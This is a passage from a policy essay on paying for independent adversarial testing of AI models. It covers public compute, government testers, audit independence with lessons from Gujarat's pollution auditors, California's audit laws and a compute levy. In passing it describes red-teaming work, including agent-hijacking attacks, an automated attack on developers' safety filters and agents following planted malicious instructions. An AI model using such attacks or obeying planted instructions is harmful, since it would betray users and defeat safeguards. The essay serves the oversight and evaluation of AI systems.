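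Such a service would suit a hospital or a bank that wants to know whether its own assistant is safe. Criminals would find it harder to exploit than direct access to the attacker model, because the operator could check who owned each target before starting and remove the working attacks from the report. Customers would share the cost of training the attacker model.

The service would suit OpenAI's competitors much less. A rival that submitted an unreleased model would give OpenAI early access to it and a list of its weaknesses. OpenAI would also decide how many attempts GPT-Red made and which version of it to use, and both choices affect the attack success rate. For OpenAI's own models, the service would only repeat tests the company already runs.

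A neutral operator could solve most of these problems. It would keep a copy of GPT-Red on isolated machines, test models from several developers using the same scenarios and number of attempts, and publish the scores but not the attacks. It could also run attackers from other sources, so that a developer couldn't do well just by training against GPT-Red. This would provide the comparison that no developer in the $20 million example had a reason to buy. OpenAI would have to trust the operator with weights derived from GPT-5.5, and the operator would need enough compute to run a frontier-sized attacker and its targets.

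## Can governments supply the compute and do the testing themselves?

A neutral operator of a model like GPT-Red would need a large computing cluster and the trust of competing developers. Governments are obvious candidates because they own some of the largest computers open to researchers and already keep secrets for companies. They can lend those computers to independent researchers or hire their own testers.

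### Public machines for researchers

The United States lends compute through the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers and teachers at US institutions time on university and national laboratory supercomputers, plus cloud credits and other services that companies donate, but it has no large machine of its own. Adversarial testing is an eligible use, since the first call for projects included work on testing AI systems and making them less vulnerable to attack. But each project gets only part of a machine for a limited time. A large training run for an attacker model has to keep updating a single set of weights, so partial allocations on ten machines in different states can't replace one large machine.

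The UK's AI Research Resource has more chips in one place. Its largest machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with roughly the computing power of an H100. The middle estimate for a run the size of GPT-Red's was 7 million H100 hours:

7,000,000 ÷ 5,448 ≈ 1,285 hours, or 54 days.

That assumes the whole machine. A project with a tenth of it would need almost a year and a half.

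The European Union had selected 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. These centres offer computing time and technical help, mainly to start-ups and smaller companies that build AI products, though researchers can apply too. Their largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 chips of the type used in Isambard-AI. The quicker application routes allow up to 50,000 chip-hours per project, which is about 70 times what NVIDIA's researchers used for their small attacker but only 0.7% of the middle estimate for GPT-Red. Applicants who want more have to compete for it. A start-up that sells adversarial testing could apply, but it would compete with projects to build European models.

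A 2025 California law, SB 53, set up a consortium to design a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which has not been built yet. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, and the work depends on money from the state budget.

| Programme | Largest machine | Is adversarial testing eligible? | Time for a 7-million-hour run on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Research Resource | Shared time on other bodies' machines | Yes | Not practical |
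| UK AI Research Resource | 5,448 chips | Yes, at least for the government's own testers, who have priority | 54 days |
| CalCompute | None yet | Probably, since the law aims at safe and ethical AI | No machine |
| EU AI factories | About 24,000 chips | Not excluded, but not the main purpose | 12 days |

The British and European machines are large enough in principle. Even if GPT-Red's run was ten times the middle estimate, JUPITER could do it in about four months, though Isambard-AI would need 17. It is less clear whether an agency would give one attacker model two months of a national supercomputer that hundreds of other projects want to use. Existing allocations are generous for small attacker models.

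Researchers also can't run a closed model on public chips unless the developer hands over the weights. They could run their attacks on those chips for free, but the developer would still charge them the same amount for queries. Public compute is therefore most useful to researchers who work with open models.

### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain founded its institute in 2023 to test advanced models. The equivalent American centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to an Associated Press report (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The British budget is therefore roughly $80 million, enough for five to six runs at the middle estimate if the institute spent it on nothing else. The institute also has priority access to the AI Research Resource, so it can use more compute than its budget alone would buy. With more than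 100 technical staff, it is much larger than the non-profit evaluators.

The institute publishes some of its attack research. In February 2026 its researchers described an automated attack on the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI put around their models to catch dangerous requests. The attack used only the access a paying customer has, but it set off a very large number of warnings as it searched. A researcher who tried this without permission would probably lose their account before the search finished, so the developers' permission mattered more here than compute. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect.

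The institute also funds outside researchers. One fund, announced in 2025, offered up to £200,000 per project for research that included safeguards against misuse. At $2 per chip-hour, a full grant would buy about 130,000 hours, which is plenty for small attackers but only about 2% of what a run like GPT-Red's would need. A larger scheme, the Alignment Project, started with £15 million and grants of up to £1 million, but it covers much more than adversarial testing. Some of its money came from Anthropic, whose models the institute tests.

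The institute's main weakness is that the government gave it no legal power to demand access to a model, so it depends on developers' consent to test anything they have not released.

### CAISSI's agreements and its $10 million

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement standards.

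CAISI is the main point of contact between AI companies and the US government on testing. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that it signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities with experts from other agencies.

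Few non-profits get access like this, but CAISSI's budget of $10 million is less than the middle estimate for the cost of one attacker run. That figure slightly understates its resources, because developers supply the models and other agencies lend staff. Even so, CAISSI could not train a large attacker without a much bigger budget or somebody else's machines.

Its published work shows what a small state tester can do. In January 2025 the centre's staff wrote new attacks to hijack an AI agent and raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. In September 2025 the centre reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those built on leading American models. The comparison came from a government that wanted American models to win, and would have been more useful to customers if it had also ranked the American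 models against each other.

CAISSI then stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August 2026, ABC News reports. The centre had also lost two directors. One was hired and fired within days in April, and his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

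NIST still does some public testing. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a separate programme that grades models on data only NIST holds, so developers can't train on the questions. But the programme is a benchmark for selected areas and doesn't replace adversarial testing.

### The unpublished American framework

Much of the authority over testing now lies outside CAISSI. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up this process:

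1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
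4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary and comes with no new money, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves the resources for the benchmark unclear. It adds that reviewers could miss risks if developers don't take part, the definition of a covered model is narrow, or the review is too short.

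Thirty days is tight for adversarial testing, since training an attacker in the earlier example took 29 days even on an unshared connection. But the benchmark has a different purpose, which is to measure how much a model can help a hacker. A model can score low on it and still obey instructions planted in an email. From what is publicly known, the American review would not do the testing that GPT-Red does, even with the same compute.

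Little is publicly known about the framework. The White House said in early August that it was complete, then declined to publish it. Only participating companies get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. The government would keep the models in high-security environments, restrict which employees could use them and log every access. These precautions address some of the developers' worries about theft. The framework leaves out many companies with less advanced systems, as well as open models, which criminals can download and alter.

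Smaller developers complained that they could not read the rules. Critics cited in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) warned that the government might be deciding who gets a head start. The Next Web argues that secret thresholds and a 30-day preview together act as a gate that companies cannot publicly challenge, whatever the order calls it.

The government has good reason to keep the benchmark itself secret, because publishing the hacking tasks would show adversaries what it considers dangerous and let developers train their models to look harmless on them. That reason hardly applies to the procedure. The government could disclose who counts as a trusted partner, what happens to a model that crosses the threshold and which law authorises the review without revealing any test questions.

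The non-profit Protect Democracy tried to get those answers by sending Freedom of Information Act requests to four agencies on 7 August 2026, and then sued them. It argued in its complaint that the records' value "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review (Protect Democracy, 2026). In mid-September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

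Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms for companies that join a related clearinghouse for software flaws. On 30 October the government withheld every record it had found on these subjects. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarises the official letter, counts 30 records totalling 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

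The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, objects that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside is in a position to catch a mistake. Its *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on fees from developers. They would be a sensible check on technical errors but a weaker one on political pressure, because the Department of Defense pays for them.

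### Who directs CAISSI?

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

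Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others expect the centre to gain influence, and perhaps funding, from being closer to the president. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and neither includes an example of a changed result. But an informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to check, and the centre had already stopped publishing, so readers would have no earlier version to compare with a softened finding.

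### Europe's power to demand a model

Unlike the British and American testers, the European Commission has the legal power to require access to a developer's model. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk that could spread across the EU. It can demand access through an interface or by other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, far more than any of the tests priced so far would cost.

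A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who must be independent of AI developers, advises the Commission. The panel can send a formal alert when it suspects that a model poses such a risk, and an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation. The Commission can appoint panel members or other outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

The experts are advisers, though, and don't bring a laboratory or a computing cluster. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, covering several kinds of risk. That would pay for many evaluations like METR's, but not for an attacker like GPT-Red. If the EU reserved two weeks on its JUPITER supercomputer for its own evaluators, it could combine a legal right to access the target model with enough compute for a strong attacker, and no other government is as well placed to do this.

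### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals that would give the US government similar powers. None had become law by early December 2026. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

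Three federal proposals would require different amounts of testing capacity. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, so the regulator would have to finish testing each one or delay its release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could work on the developer's machines, which could reduce the compute the government needs, but the program would require many skilled staff, and most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have more freedom but fewer requirements to test models against.

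Requiring a regulator to evaluate models doesn't give it the money to do so. With CAISSI's current funding of $10 million, a regulator that had to approve every advanced model would either run shallow tests or rely on the developers' own results.

### Is the state a better tester than a non-profit?

The best argument for state testing is that government testers can hold security clearances. Someone who checks whether a model can help build a weapon needs secret information that governments can't freely share with a non-profit. Developers also seem more willing to give a model without safeguards to an agency with classified facilities. The argument is much weaker for prompt injection, because the attacks are ordinary text and university researchers already find them.

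Governments can also act on what they find. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, a power METR has never had. State testers also don't need a fee or credits from the company they are testing, though the British and American institutes still need its consent.

Hiring is a problem, and money alone would solve it only slowly. Epoch AI estimates that one of the most sought-after AI researchers earns more than three times CAISSI's entire budget. But the British institute has built a team that finds new attacks on leading models, so a government can attract good people without matching those salaries. Losing two directors in four months probably harmed CAISSI more than its pay scales did.

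The most serious objection is secrecy. If a government tests a model and tells only the developer, the flaw may get fixed, but customers and other researchers learn nothing from the results. ABC News contrasts this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls and shares the data with the public. Unlike crash data, details of a model's flaws can help people exploit them, so AI testers have to withhold more. They could still publish scores, as the American centre did in 2025.

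Britain's record suggests that a state tester need not be secretive or politically directed. But unless Parliament made publication a legal duty, a minister could stop the British institute from publishing as quickly as the American publications ended. A government that wants people to trust its tests abroad, or after the next election, has reason to put that duty into law and to pay for some testers it doesn't direct.

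For now, the White House is relying on AI companies to pay for safety audits. Leading developers have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

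## How could private testers be paid and kept independent?

Leading developers have agreed to hire auditors, who will depend on the companies they audit for their fees. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, also calls for outside evaluators. President Trump called the one-page pact "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it has no legal force. According to Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), it also doesn't specify who qualifies as an evaluator, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both comply with audits of very different quality. Desai is right about this gap, though she runs a firm that sells accredited audits and would gain from stricter rules.

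A company that chooses its tester can replace it next year, so a tester who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. Testers who take no fee avoid that pressure, but they still need the developer's permission and often its credits, as METR did in the Hugging Face investigation.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on this problem comes from environmental audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there have to submit an audit every year. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. Under the system that began in 1996, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, subject to seemingly strict safeguards. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their certificate for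 inaccurate reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the system still produced unreliable reports. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

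The researchers worked with the regulator to try a different system. Their study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions, and they placed 233 of them at random under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
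3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come only from better firms taking part.

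The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants risked the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

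Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Reported readings jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests it helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. The higher fee alone would probably have achieved little. Measuring properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, and the pool paid only 21,000 more than plants had paid. Without the repeat visits, an auditor could have kept the extra money and continued to invent readings.

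The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They followed it for only two years, and warn that the colleges doing the repeat readings might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

### How much carries over to AI?

Private testers of AI models have the same conflict of interest, and a price too low to cover the work is also a warning sign here. Ten thousand attempts on an AI agent cost $7,000 to $23,000 at the prices in the CocoaBench example. A tester who sells a test of that size for $5,000, without free credits, can't have made all those attempts. If testers had to report how many attempts they made and who paid for them, readers could spot such cases.

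Repeat checks would work well for some results. If the developer keeps the tested version of the model and the first tester saves the attacks, a second tester can rerun them and should get a similar success rate. This may be easier than repeating a pollution reading, because a saved model stays the same while emissions change from day to day.

It is much harder to check whether the first tester searched well enough. An honest tester can miss flaws, as the university attacker's early failures against GPT-5.6 Terra showed. A second team that finds a new flaw may have been more honest, more skilled or luckier.

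This affects how far repeat checks can deter cheating. A dishonest clean report pays off for the tester if

G > q × d × L

where G is what the tester gains from pleasing the client, q is the chance of a repeat check, d is the chance that the check exposes the false report, and L is what the tester then loses. Suppose that a renewed contract is worth $1 million. With q at 20%, as in Gujarat, and a check that always exposes a false report, the tester must stand to lose at least $5 million. If the check works only half the time, the figure rises to $10 million. A small non-profit may not have that much future income to lose, so the checks would have to be more frequent.

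A possible remedy is to hide a known flaw in a copy of the model and see whether the tester reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite theoretical work by the economist David Rahman on contracts in which the person paying an inspector secretly changes what is being inspected. They did not need to do this in Gujarat, where pollution already varied. Planting flaws would expose testers who don't look for flaws or don't report them, though a tester could find the planted flaw and still miss the real ones.

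Random assignment is also harder in a small field. Forty-two audit firms took part in the first year of the Gujarat study, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, and few outside groups can test them in depth. These groups also have different specialties. Goodfire, for example, studies the internal workings of models and could not easily swap assignments with a team that runs hacking tests. A random draw would have to be among testers with similar skills, and there might be only two or three. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about a client, which seems sensible for AI developers because their internal systems are complicated.

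The greatest difference from AI testing is that Gujarat's regulator could shut a plant after a bad result. The plants that changed were mostly those at risk of serious penalties. Even a perfectly honest AI tester might change very little if it had no right to publish its results and no regulator to act on them.

### California's voluntary audits

California passed two laws on AI auditors in 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September.

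SB 813 creates a category of state-approved tester called an independent verification organisation. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, approval criteria and suspension procedures for these organisations. The deadline is for publishing these rules, so the first organisations may be approved later. Developers will have hired their first auditors under the White House arrangements by then.

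The law requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is not controlled by the company it assesses. Approved organisations may accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a company can still give next year's contract to a more lenient tester.

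Under SB 813, developers don't have to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California. The bill doesn't require anyone to give testers compute, credits or access to a model. Each approved organisation must report once a year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to publish its findings about any particular model.

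Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given developers a stronger reason to take part. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), one version would have required courts in certain lawsuits to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. The final law lets a court consider an audit but does not make it conclusive. Dropping the presumption was probably wise while companies could choose their own certifiers, because a lenient certificate would have given them a strong advantage in court.

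The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct "covered" audits, which check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. These probably include audits of whether a developer follows the safety plan that California's SB 53 requires it to publish. A university team that attacks a commercial model for a research paper probably would not need to register.

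AB 1405 has more detailed independence rules, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026):

- Auditors may not check their own work, such as a safety system they helped to design.
- People who worked for the audited company on the matter under audit may not join the audit team for 12 months.
- Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it.
- Auditors may not take on an audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. A reasonable fee does not count.

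An earlier version would also have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law does not include that rule, so an auditor can join the company as soon as the audit ends.

Under AB 1405, the auditor must give the audited company a report that covers the results, any parts of the agreed scope left unassessed and any important gaps in access or evidence. A tester with a slow connection or a ten-day window would have to explain how that affected the results. But the bill does not require anyone to publish the report.

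The register may be expensive for what it does. Officials expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The upper figure equals the whole budget of CAISI, the American government's testing centre. Registration fees may cover the register's running costs. If 100 auditors split $5 million a year equally, each would pay $50,000, which a large accounting firm could afford more easily than a small team of specialists.

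Reactions to the laws were mixed. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights non-profit, told the trade publication CIO Dive that they were a first step towards a system in which more audits are required or expected. OpenAI said in a blog post, quoted in the same article, that it would prefer federal requirements but welcomed California's move. The software industry group BSA considered state rules for verification organisations premature, but was pleased that late amendments had made clear that audits were optional. Bogen's organisation warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

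Gujarat's experience lends some support to that warning, because certificates and penalties did not make its auditors honest. California relies on similar safeguards and also lets the company choose and pay its tester. Its two laws will make it easier to find a qualified tester and to remove one caught being dishonest, but neither provides for routine repeat tests.

### A clearinghouse that assigns auditors

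*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment. A new federal body would accredit private auditors, fund their work through an industry fee that developers opt into, and assign auditors to audits, so developers could no longer pick the tester most likely to please them.

The federation wants private auditors to do this work partly because it thinks recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so a president who could influence other agencies might be able to influence its choice of auditors. Assigning auditors by a published random draw would limit that risk better than letting an official choose them.

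The memo draws on existing systems, including financial auditing. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress set up a board in 2002 to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies, funded mostly by a compulsory fee on those companies. But the companies still hire their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the American securities regulator had told Congress that companies should have to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. The clearinghouse would go further by taking the choice of auditor away from the company.

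Because the fee is optional, developers can stay out if they expect a bad result or would rather let their competitors pay for the system. Large customers, including governments, could change this by refusing to buy models that had not gone through the clearinghouse. Without that pressure, a compulsory fee would be more reliable.

### Grants and free credits

Developers already pay for some outside research through a shared fund. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. The fund is meant partly to support new ways to evaluate and attack models. Pooling the money makes a grant less dependent on any single company. A researcher who embarrasses one donor might still get support from the others, although all four companies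 could still prefer research that doesn't embarrass any of them.

The fund is small for the work it would have to pay for. Its initial $10 million is less than the $14 million middle estimate for one training run like GPT-Red's. The fund could instead pay for dozens of small attacker models and the researchers to study them, which is probably a better use of the money.

Individual developers also give away credits. OpenAI's general programme for researchers has offered up to $1,000 per application, though invited testers such as METR get far more. At 70 cents per agent task, $1,000 buys about 1,400 attempts, which is enough for a modest test but far short of the 2.1 million runs in the earlier example of training an attacker.

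Credits cost a developer less than their face value. Anthropic had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Even if all of that spending had gone to serving customers and none to research, it would have come to about 55 cents per dollar of revenue. On those averages, $100 of credits would cost the company at most about $55 in compute. Developers can therefore afford to give credits generously, but testers can't spend them on chips to train an attacker or on salaries.

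Philanthropists provide money that testers can spend more freely. In 2024, METR announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, a group of donors. The following year, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, planned to give about $40 million for technical AI safety research, including work on attacks and defences. These grants can pay staff and let a tester refuse a developer's money. But they can't provide access to a closed model before its release, and donors can later choose to fund something else.

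Philanthropic money can also have ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, a donor to the AI Safety Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, invested in the same round. These investments don't show that a grant influenced a result, but a tester that wants the public to trust its comparison of Anthropic with OpenAI should disclose such ties, and would do better with several unrelated donors.

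### Marriages, job moves and movements

Some critics object to the testers' personal connections more than to their funding. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives describe the existing evaluators as too close to the leading developers. Others dislike the evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has helped finance much AI safety research.

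METR's ties to AI developers have attracted particular attention. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. METR also hired someone who had just left Anthropic. It says it takes no funding from frontier developers, which doesn't rule out using their free credits.

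Defenders of such arrangements reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at a leading developer know best how to test its models. That is a good reason to hire them, but it hardly justifies letting them test their former employer straight away. Under AB 1405's 12-month rule, METR's new employee could help audit OpenAI immediately, but could not audit work in which they had recently played a significant part at Anthropic. The rule about relationships could cover a marriage, though the auditor or the agency would have to interpret the word "reasonably".

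Testers who share a movement's beliefs are harder to regulate, because those beliefs don't give them an obvious financial reason to mislead. A tester who thinks AI may be catastrophic could exaggerate its risks, and one who sells software could play them down. Having people with different views repeat the tests would help more than excluding either kind of tester. For example, Booz Allen, a large contractor that already evaluates AI systems for clients, could repeat a sample of a safety non-profit's tests.

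Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. The developers have the necessary skills and compute, but each would learn its competitor's weaknesses and would gain from exaggerating them. Curi reports that some people think the plan is unlikely for that reason.

### How the schemes compare

| Scheme | Who pays? | Who chooses the tester? | Who supplies the compute? | Who decides on publication? |
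|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit under the White House accord | The developer | The developer | A matter for the contract | A matter for the contract |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Usually the developer | The developer, with the state setting qualifications | No requirement in either law | No duty to publish results; under AB 1405 the report goes to the audited company |
| Proposed federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Fees would have to cover it, or developers provide it | The clearinghouse's terms would have to settle it |
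| AI Safety Fund | Developers and philanthropists | The fund | Grants can cover some of it | The grant terms |
| Free credits | The developer | The developer | The developer, for running its own models | The terms of access |
| Philanthropic grants | Donors | Donors choose whom to support | Grants, often with developers' credits | The tester, except for confidential material |
| Gujarat experiment | A central pool | A random draw | The flat fee covered the measurements | Reports went to the plant and the regulator |

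Of the arrangements in the table, only the clearinghouse and the Gujarat pool give auditors paid work without letting the audited company choose its auditor.

### What would a levy cost a developer?

A compulsory fee based on compute spending would raise the most from the companies that train the largest models. Suppose a testing pool needs $100 million a year. This invented budget would cover two attackers the size of GPT-Red ($28 million at the middle estimate), 60 staff ($30 million), running the models and repeating tests ($32 million), and training environments ($10 million).

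Anthropic's accounts show what share of one developer's spending this would take:

1. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026.
2. Doubling that gives about $17.9 billion for a year. The real figure is probably higher if spending grew in the second half.
3. $100 million ÷ $17.9 billion = 0.56%.

Anthropic could therefore fund the entire pool with about half a percent of its spending on compute and infrastructure. If four developers with similar spending split the cost, each would pay 0.14% of its spending. Anthropic alone could cover CAISSI's $10 million budget with less than 0.06% of its spending.

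The size of GPT-Red's run is the biggest uncertainty in the budget. If such a run took 10^26 operations, two of them would cost $278 million and the pool would need $350 million. That is 2% of Anthropic's yearly figure, or 0.5% each if four similar companies split it. Developers of that size could still afford this, but no existing philanthropic grant or government testing budget is close to $350 million.

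Unlike a fixed sum, a percentage levy would raise more as companies spend more on compute. As targets improve, testers will need better attackers, and the companies building those targets will be spending more. Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute in total (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A 0.1% levy on the full amount would raise $567 million over the life of the plan.

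Charging every developer a levy at the same rate would burden small ones and raise little money. At 0.56%, a company that spends $10 million on compute would contribute only $56,000, so exempting companies below a threshold would cost the pool almost nothing. Desai makes a similar point about audits, saying they could become too expensive for smaller developers to take part. The pool could test smaller developers' models for free.

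Developers could meet part of the levy with computing time instead of money. This would suit work that has to stay on a developer's machines for security, such as tests of an unreleased model. But a developer that supplies all the compute can see what testers are doing and slow them down, so the pool would need enough cash to rent its own chips to train attacker models.

Money alone would not give testers access to models, so a law that imposed the levy would also have to require developers to grant it, as the European Commission can already do under the EU's AI Act. The law would also have to give testers the right to publish their scores.
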